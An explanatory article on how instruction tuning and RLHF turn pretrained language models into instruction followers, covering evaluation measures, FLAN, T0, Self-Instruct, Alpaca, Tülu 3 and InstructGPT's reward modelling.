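# Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they make language models follow instructions, and what they add to pretraining

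## What a pretrained model does with an instruction

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for turning a language model that continues text into one that does what people ask. Both come after pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good answers. RLHF then trains it using people's judgements of which answers are better. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in broadly this way, though their developers have since added a good deal to it. What the two methods add depends on how a pretrained model already responds to an instruction.

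### Continuing a text

A language model works on tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a high probability to text people wrote. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and any training after that is called post-training.

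To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The temperature setting divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the program always takes the top one (greedy decoding). Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that the right settings alone can make a base model answer reasonably well.

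A base model given the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with a recipe. It may also continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). On the web, a sentence like this might appear in a list of requests, a forum post or a language exercise, and its wording doesn't show that anyone is waiting for an answer. The model has learned what tends to follow such a sentence, which is often another similar request.

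GPT-3 did this when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", then similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution, according to OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022). In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the model as trying to "guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage", which is a fair account of the training objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point. Predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a model can get better at one without getting better at the other.

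Pretrained models follow instructions much less well than their instruction-tuned versions. Hewitt and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, with an instruction-tuned version of the same model, and a judge preferred the base model's answer 2.4% of the time. Because the developers might have included instructions in the pretraining text, a practice that was already spreading in 2024, they repeated the test on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally done so. Its base version won 4.7% of the time. A newer "base" model may well answer the tiramisu request directly because it saw instructions during pretraining, so differences between old and new base models may partly reflect this practice.

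### Prompting and in-context learning

A base model can produce the tiramisu recipe without further training if its input is a text that the recipe would naturally continue. A page that begins like a cookbook, with a complete recipe for pancakes followed by the heading "Tiramisu", usually works. Arranging the input this way is called prompting.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, studied this systematically. In its zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only an instruction in plain language. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The model's weights do not change in any of the three settings. Brown and colleagues called the effect in-context learning because the model does the task using what is in its context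 and keeps nothing afterwards.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score matched that of the best models trained specifically for the task that also had no access to reference documents. Even with few-shot prompting, GPT-3 struggled on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew.

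Examples help a pretrained model partly because an instruction on its own can leave the form of the answer unclear. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. They mention a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might wonder which columns to include. A model may therefore score poorly in the zero-shot setting because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but produces the wrong kind of text.

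It is less clear what "learning" means here. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that in-context learning can be read as a form of pattern completion. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met during pretraining. The same question arises, and matters much more, when further training changes the model's weights.

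Few-shot prompting is inconvenient for ordinary users because somebody has to write the examples. Two of the OpenAI researchers behind Ouyang and colleagues' paper spent an hour each competing to find the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors rated GPT-3's answers clearly higher with the winning text, but training on good answers improved the ratings more.

### Three meanings of "following instructions"

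People use "following instructions" to mean at least three things: doing the task, obeying explicit constraints such as a word limit or a format, and serving an intention the person didn't spell out. The three usually go together, but an invented request can help separate them: "Give me a recipe for tiramisu in under 100 words. It's for my daughter's sixth birthday party." Here are four possible responses.

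| Response | Does the task | Under 100 words | Suits the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic recipe in 90 words, with espresso, Marsala and raw egg | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Recipe in 160 words, with cocoa for the coffee and no alcohol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seventy words on the history of tiramisu | No | Yes | No |
| One more request, for a chocolate cake in under 100 words | No | Yes | No |

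The last row shows typical base-model behaviour and is within the word limit. Which of the two recipes is better depends on how much the parent cares about the limit and on whether the tiramisu is for adults.

Ouyang and colleagues kept these meanings partly separate. Their contractors, called labelers, marked whether an answer attempted the wrong task and whether it met the constraints in the instruction, then rated its overall quality from 1 to 7. They did not rate intention separately, but were to infer it as best they could and skip requests that were too unclear. The labelers had not written the requests, as Ouyang and colleagues concede, so they could guess wrong about what a customer wanted.

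Developers have since had to decide how far a model should act on such guesses. OpenAI gives its answer in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 post announcing the latest revision, OpenAI writes that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The company now names faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the Model Spec.

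There is still a chain of command, so intention does not simply override instructions. In the summary given by Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged this hierarchy basically unchanged. He quotes passages in which OpenAI warns of two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions "only literally" is least useful in cases nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's. OpenAI recommends that the model raise the consideration and leave the decision to the user. For the birthday party, that would mean giving the short recipe, noting the coffee and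 alcohol, and offering to swap them. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### How researchers measure it

Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on human preference. Labelers compared several answers to the same request, and the main result was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beat another's. This method works even for requests that have no answer key, such as a short story or a birthday recipe. But the judgments are noisy. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The winner also depends on what the labelers prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first in the final evaluation. Finally, a win rate doesn't show why an answer won. Labelers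 could prefer the 160-word recipe because it leaves out alcohol or merely because it has more detail.

Human labelers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a strong language model as the judge. AlpacaEval compares two models' answers to a fixed set of instructions, and the 2.4% for Llama-2-7B above comes from it. Hewitt and colleagues used its length-controlled version, which corrects for judges' bias toward longer answers. In their experience, models that produce typical base-model output have a win rate in the low single digits against an instruction-tuned counterpart, while models that give reasonable answers win more than 10% of the time. In MT-Bench, a judge, usually GPT-4, scores an answer from 1 to 10 and then scores the reply to a follow-up question. Both benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but a judging model may miss a factual error in a fluent answer, and it has no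 more information than a labeler about what the user had in mind.

More explicit criteria can fix some of this. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes giving GPT-5 Thinking the Model Spec and an answer, and having it grade how well the answer complies. The company first tested its scoring rubrics on sample answers that people had labelled as compliant or not, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. This ties the grade to a written standard but doesn't test whether the standard is right.

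Constraints can be checked more strictly, because code can count words or confirm that an answer is valid JSON without relying on a judge's taste. IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, consists of about 500 prompts with instructions that code can check. IFBench, a 2025 successor from the Allen Institute for AI, uses constraints that IFEval lacks to test whether models have learned to obey constraints in general or only familiar ones. But these checks can pass a response that doesn't do the task. A word counter would pass three of the four responses in the table, including the one that asks for a chocolate cake.

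Task accuracy, the share of answers that match a known correct one, is the oldest measure, and Brown and colleagues used it for TriviaQA. It only works for tasks that have a correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Accuracy is also harder to interpret for a base model because, as already mentioned, a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding the format.

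### Counting success over many attempts

All these measures are usually computed from one answer per request. A model that draws its tokens at random can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made it a standard measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where they used it to evaluate Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests.

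Drawing k answers once per problem gives an unstable estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would contain at least one of them. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those contain no correct answer, so

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

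where the expectation is an average over problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a problem with 50 correct answers out of 200. Then pass@1 is 0.25, and the formula puts pass@10 at about 0.95. A tempting shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.94 here, which is the figure the guide prints. The shortcut is biased, and the error can be much bigger: with one correct answer in 100 and k = 100, the formula gives 1 and the shortcut 0.63.

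Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Part of that difference comes from problems the model rarely solves. Chen and colleagues show one that a single attempt solves with probability 0.005, so a hundred attempts would include a correct program about 39% of the time. The best sampling temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts help when only one has to work.

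A high pass@100 is not much use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. A version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions solved 77.5% of the problems within 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the attempt with the highest average token probability, without consulting the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%.

Research on post-training has tried to answer two questions. The smaller is what the gain depends on, with model size and the variety of training tasks as the main candidates. The larger, which that gap bears on, is whether post-training gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already had more reliably. In the 2022 post with the moon-landing example, OpenAI leaned towards the second view, writing that its training "unlocks" capabilities that were hard to reach by prompting. It argued that the procedure used less than 2% of the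 compute and data of pretraining, which was too little to teach the model much. This argument makes the claim plausible but doesn't test it, and the 2% figure describes OpenAI's methods at the time.

Pass@k can help test whether training has added a new ability. If training raises pass@1 on problems the base model solved at least once in a hundred attempts, it has made an existing ability more reliable. A trained model that solves problems the base model failed every time suggests a new ability, but the base model might still have solved them with a thousand attempts, a higher temperature or a better prompt.

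## Instruction tuning: training on instructions with worked answers

In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. But each training example is a request followed by a reply, and normally only the model's predictions of the reply count towards its score.

### The loss

Write $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the answer, which has $|y|$ tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

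$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the instruction. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token contributes 0.11 to the sum. At 0.2 it contributes 1.61. The model predicts each token from the instruction and the earlier tokens of the answer in the dataset, never from an attempt of its own. It therefore sees one good answer per example and gets no information about how good its other possible answers would have been.

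The instruction's tokens usually serve only as context. They receive no gradient, so errors in predicting them do not change the model's parameters (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). Some researchers do train on them. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares training on both the question and the answer with training on the answer alone, and calls only the second SFT. Training on the instruction also teaches the model to write requests, which base models already do even when it is unwanted.

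### From a labelled dataset to a training text

In 2021, few collections of instructions with answers existed, but researchers had many labelled datasets for language tasks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) turned such datasets into instructions with answers by using templates, which are sentences with slots for the data. One template is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The example below applies it to an invented row of data.

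| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Row in the dataset | Premise: Maria sold her bicycle on Friday. Hypothesis: Maria owned a bicycle. Label: 0 |
| Input template | If [premise] is true, is it also true that [hypothesis]? |
| Target template | "yes" for label 0, "maybe" for 1, "no" for 2 |
| Instruction | If Maria sold her bicycle on Friday is true, is it also true that Maria owned a bicycle? |
| Answer | yes |

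Only the "yes" counts toward the loss. The instruction is a little awkward, as templated text often is, and another template might phrase the question for the same row quite differently. Sanh and colleagues put out an open call for templates and collected 2,073 from 36 contributors, covering 177 datasets.

Current work assembles the text similarly. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) describes putting a "User:" label before each prompt, the response on the next line and an end-of-text marker after it. Several examples then go into one sequence of 4,096 tokens, which avoids computation on padding. If the end marker counts as part of the answer, the model also learns when to stop.

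### FLAN

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google Research established the method with an experiment reported in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. They gathered 62 public datasets and grouped them into twelve types of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by having the model write a film review instead of classifying the sentiment of one. Classification prompts ended with a list of the allowed answers.

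Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset and gave no extra sampling weight for examples beyond the first 3,000, to stop the biggest datasets from dominating. They trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 246 million tokens in total, or one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text.

They called the result FLAN, though it was several models. To test natural language inference, they trained a model without any inference datasets. To test translation, they trained another without any translation datasets, and they did the same for each of the other clusters they evaluated. The table gives some of the results. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

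| Held-out dataset | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (WMT'14) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 71.6 | 92.6 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial inference (ANLI, round 2) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 35.4 | 43.9 |

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the template that did best on a small development set for each dataset, whereas the table shows FLAN's average over templates. The choice of template can matter, since the standard deviation between templates was 14.7 points on one small inference dataset. GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT is better evidence of what instruction tuning did.

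On translation and sentiment, FLAN without examples did about as well as its base model, LaMDA-PT, with five. LaMDA-PT could evidently translate French but needed examples to show that a translation was wanted. When Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". For the scores in the table, they gave the base model GPT-3-style prompts, which suit it better. FLAN also beat the few-shot base model on StoryCloze and ANLI, by 8.5 and 6.4 points. This could mean that instruction tuning improved the underlying ability, although a few examples are not necessarily the best prompt for a base model.

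FLAN did less well on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, beating LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets of this kind. Its StoryCloze score was clearly higher, but on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei and colleagues argue that instructions add almost nothing to such tasks because they already match the pretraining objective.

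Sanh and colleagues found some support for this with T0, their instruction-tuned model. T0's median score on HellaSwag was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 57.93% without them. On Winogrande, another of the seven datasets, removing the instructions made no substantial difference. FLAN's failure suggests that much of its gain elsewhere came from getting the model to recognise which task it had been given. Instruction tuning usually added little where the base model already recognised the task.

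### What counts as an unseen task

FLAN's scores are impressive only if the test tasks were new to it, and researchers at the time defined "unseen" in several ways. On the loosest definition, a dataset is unseen if it was not in the training mix, even if another dataset for the same task was. A model could then be trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another. Wei and colleagues required the dataset's whole cluster of similar tasks to be absent from training. They also removed other clusters that seemed too close, such as paraphrase detection when testing natural language inference.

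Sanh and colleagues held out four whole types of task: inference, coreference, word-sense disambiguation and sentence completion. Their split was somewhat looser than Wei and colleagues', because T0 trained on paraphrase detection before being tested on inference. But their test was harder in another way, because a single model had to handle all four held-out types, while each FLAN model had to handle only one held-out cluster. T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

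For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks with written definitions. They formally count a task as unseen if the model has not trained on instances of it. This criterion would be weak on its own, because one dataset can yield several tasks, such as answering its questions and writing new ones. In practice, they held out 154 tasks from twelve categories and dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Their tasks are still much smaller than FLAN's clusters, so the two papers' counts of unseen tasks are not comparable.

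None of these rules covers pretraining. Sanh and colleagues note that the web is full of trivia questions listed with their answers, which amount to training data for question answering. They suspect that such text explains much of base models' zero-shot ability. Wei and colleagues checked FLAN's test sets against the pretraining text and found that over 99% of the examples in two reading-comprehension datasets overlapped with it. The overlap was nearly always in the passage rather than in the question and answer, and across all the datasets they saw no sign that it had raised scores much. A held-out task in this literature is therefore one that the model was not trained on during instruction tuning, though it may well have been seen in pretraining.

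### Whether the instruction matters

FLAN's training differs from pretraining in that it covers many tasks and includes instructions. Wei and colleagues separated their effects by training versions without instructions. One was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." In another, each input was labelled with the names of the task and dataset. Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, the version with labels 47.0, and the version with bare inputs 37.3.

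The first gap probably overstates the value of instructions, because the model trained on bare inputs was first given instructions in the test. The model trained with labels was also tested with labels, and it still scored eight points below the model trained on instructions. A plausible reason is that the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives little indication of the task, while a new instruction is made up of familiar words. FLAN still failed to follow some simple instructions. It failed when asked for the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

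Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, were more sceptical. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, whose prompts contain a task definition and worked examples. They cut the definition down to the list of possible labels for classification tasks and deleted it for tasks with free-text answers. The model did almost as well as one trained on the full definitions. In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked examples with ones that had wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training instances per task, but the correct examples had a slight advantage with 200.

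Kung and Peng then compared the classification results with guessing. Before training, the model's output was one of the allowed labels only 27% of the time. Training on a single instance per task raised this to 97%, and accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%. Picking an allowed label at random scores 42.6%, so at that point the model had learned little beyond the format of an answer. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the additional data taught it more than the format.

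Their experiments don't quite show that models ignore instructions, because each one left another clue in the prompt. Models could infer the task from two worked examples when the definition was missing, and they still had the definition when the example was wrong. FLAN's prompts had no examples, which may be why removing the instructions hurt its performance more. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on far more varied instructions. Shortening the definitions lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification tasks and by 9.6 on free-text tasks, where the deleted text had carried more information. They tested no larger model.

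Hewitt and colleagues later went further and trained models on answers alone, and the models still learned to follow instructions, which is evidence of what pretraining already supplies. Models of FLAN's period seem to have used any cue that identified the task, and much of the early gain seems to have come from learning the form of the answer.

### Instructions written by models

Academic datasets were weighted towards classification and short-answer tasks, while OpenAI's customers mostly sent open-ended requests. Paying people to write better examples is slow and expensive, and people tend to invent familiar tasks. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the examples instead.

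Self-Instruct began with 175 tasks written by hand. At each step, the base GPT-3 model received eight instructions as examples, six written by people and two from earlier rounds, and generated more. GPT-3 then generated an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it generated the label first and then an input to match, because generating the input first produced too many examples with the same label. For example, when asked for sentences to check for grammar errors, it mostly wrote correct ones. A filter discarded instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

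Many of these were wrong. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were valid throughout. Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on them anyway. Its score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. An OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Part of the gain came from learning to stop, since the original GPT-3 tended to run on with irrelevant and repetitive text. Human raters also judged answers to 252 new instructions on topics such as email and social media. The trained model was only 5% behind OpenAI's and did far better than GPT-3 trained on the academic collections.

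Apart from the 175 seed tasks and the filtering rules, everything in this training data came from GPT-3 itself, so the gain is unlikely to be new knowledge. But the trained model's results improved by 10% when Wang, Kordi and colleagues had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the answers.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) took that second route from the start. The Stanford group had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on them in three hours for less than $100. In a small blind comparison on the Self-Instruct test instructions, five of the authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Training on the stronger model's answers had reproduced their style more reliably than their accuracy. Alpaca learned to give similarly short answers, but it made things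 up more often. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma.

### Current recipes

Most developers now combine all these sources, and some publish the proportions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published the complete data and code for a set of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The supervised stage of training uses 939,344 prompts, which fall into these categories.

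| Category | Prompts | Share | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% | Problems and solutions written by GPT-4o |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | Evol CodeAlpaca, an existing coding dataset |
| General | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat, real users' conversations with GPT-4 |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% | Harmful and adversarial requests |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN v2, a successor to FLAN's collection |
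| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% | Aya, an existing multilingual dataset |
| Precise constraints | 29,980 | 3% | Instructions written by GPT-4o |

Classic academic tasks like those in FLAN once made up the whole training mix. They are now about a tenth of it, and mathematics and code make up half. A model that writes thousands of problems tends to repeat itself, so Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked GPT-4o to write a problem to suit each person.

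They also removed or replaced training data that overlapped with their benchmarks, and kept a second set of benchmarks whose scores they did not look at during development. "Unseen" means something different here than it does in FLAN, because the training data deliberately covers the skills being tested. For instance, the precise-constraint examples use the same 25 constraint types as the IFEval benchmark. A high IFEval score therefore shows that the model learned those constraints, and Lambert and colleagues built a separate test with different ones.

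The Allen Institute for AI, which led Tülu 3, made the supervised stage larger for its Olmo 3 models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 2.1 million examples. These include 227,579 on tool use (calls to outside software), which has no category of its own in the Tülu 3 mix. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes replacing old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. The developers also started this stage from a model that had already received supervised training on reasoning, and found that this helped significantly.

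Small models are now trained on large instruction datasets too. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters, meant to run on a device, that was trained on 3.16 million supervised examples totaling 1.83 billion tokens. That is about seven times as many tokens as FLAN's training used, for a model over 400 times smaller. Its developers sort the data into 1,511 fine-grained categories and generate examples to fill gaps. Developers can also do without new human writing. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a full post-training recipe that relies on public datasets and synthetic prompts, with no newly commissioned annotation.

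Developers usually train on the data only once or twice. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best results after about one and a half passes over a mix of data ranging from mathematics to role-playing. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends about two passes, and adding new examples rather than repeating old ones further. Its experiments train models on single tasks, where repetition is riskier. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on customer-support data, its IFEval accuracy was 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. Long supervised training on narrow data can thus weaken a model's general ability to follow instructions.

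Some researchers are moving instruction tuning into pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) matches templates, derived mainly from questions people wrote, to pretraining documents and extracts enough instruction-answer pairs to fill a pretraining corpus. A model trained this way would have no earlier version trained only to continue text, so it would be harder to tell what instruction tuning adds.

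In Tülu 3, at least, training after the supervised stage improved the model further. After the supervised stage, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on grade-school mathematics and 72.8% on IFEval, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was only 12.4%. The win rate rose to 33.5% after the next stage, which trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

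## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the method

Tülu 3 improved after its supervised stage by training on comparisons between answers, which provide information that demonstrations lack about how good the model's own answers are. This kind of training developed from RLHF, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

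### From simulated robots to summaries

Researchers first used the method for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define with a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices. Because its predictions served as the reward, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

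In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labelers chose the best of four continuations of a book passage instead of scoring each one, because people found it hard to assign fine-grained numbers consistently. After the model was trained using 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a cheerful tone and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

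The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, yet labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model learned the labelers' preference for copied sentences, which the researchers did not want.

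In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with their labelers than earlier work had, and the labelers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training rather than continuously, which made quality easier to control. They argued for the method because people comparing two summaries can distinguish a serious error, such as a made-up fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms, while the usual supervised loss does not.

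### InstructGPT's three stages

Ouyang and colleagues extended the procedure from summaries to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labeling, and labelers preferred the outputs of even the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the full-size GPT-3. The table gives the number of training prompts for each stage.

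| Stage | Prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote most of the prompts for the supervised stage because customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Some of these prompts combine the same instruction with different worked examples, so their count slightly overstates the number of distinct instructions. Customers' prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Ouyang and colleagues took no more than 200 from any one user and filtered out personal information.

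The supervised stage is the instruction tuning described earlier, run for 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations outside its training set, but further passes still improved its reward-model score and human ratings. This is an early sign that writing answers labelers like is a different skill from predicting their exact words.

For the second stage, the models wrote four to nine answers to each prompt and a labeler ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, although the labeler reads only about twice as many answers. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped.

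These pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in up to K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt at once, which also meant the model had to process each answer only once.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs one number for the whole answer instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used it to train policies of every size because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable.

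No labeler ever supplies this number, so training has to infer it from the rankings. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a strength of $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward, and assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring one answer is its share of the two strengths. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,

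$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The second step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$, and $\sigma$ is the resulting logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

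Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. As in instruction tuning, this means lowering a negative log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs from a prompt and then over prompts. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other. It then predicts that preference with a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores the prediction is 50% and the loss 0.69. If the model has the two in the wrong order by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, so training corrects that pair more strongly.

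Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and a raw score means little by itself. In the data for *Rufus-Air*, one reward model gave preferred answers an average of 17.1 on one public dataset and −4.2 on another. The gaps between preferred and rejected answers differed much less, at about 5.0 points on the first dataset and 4.2 on the second. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

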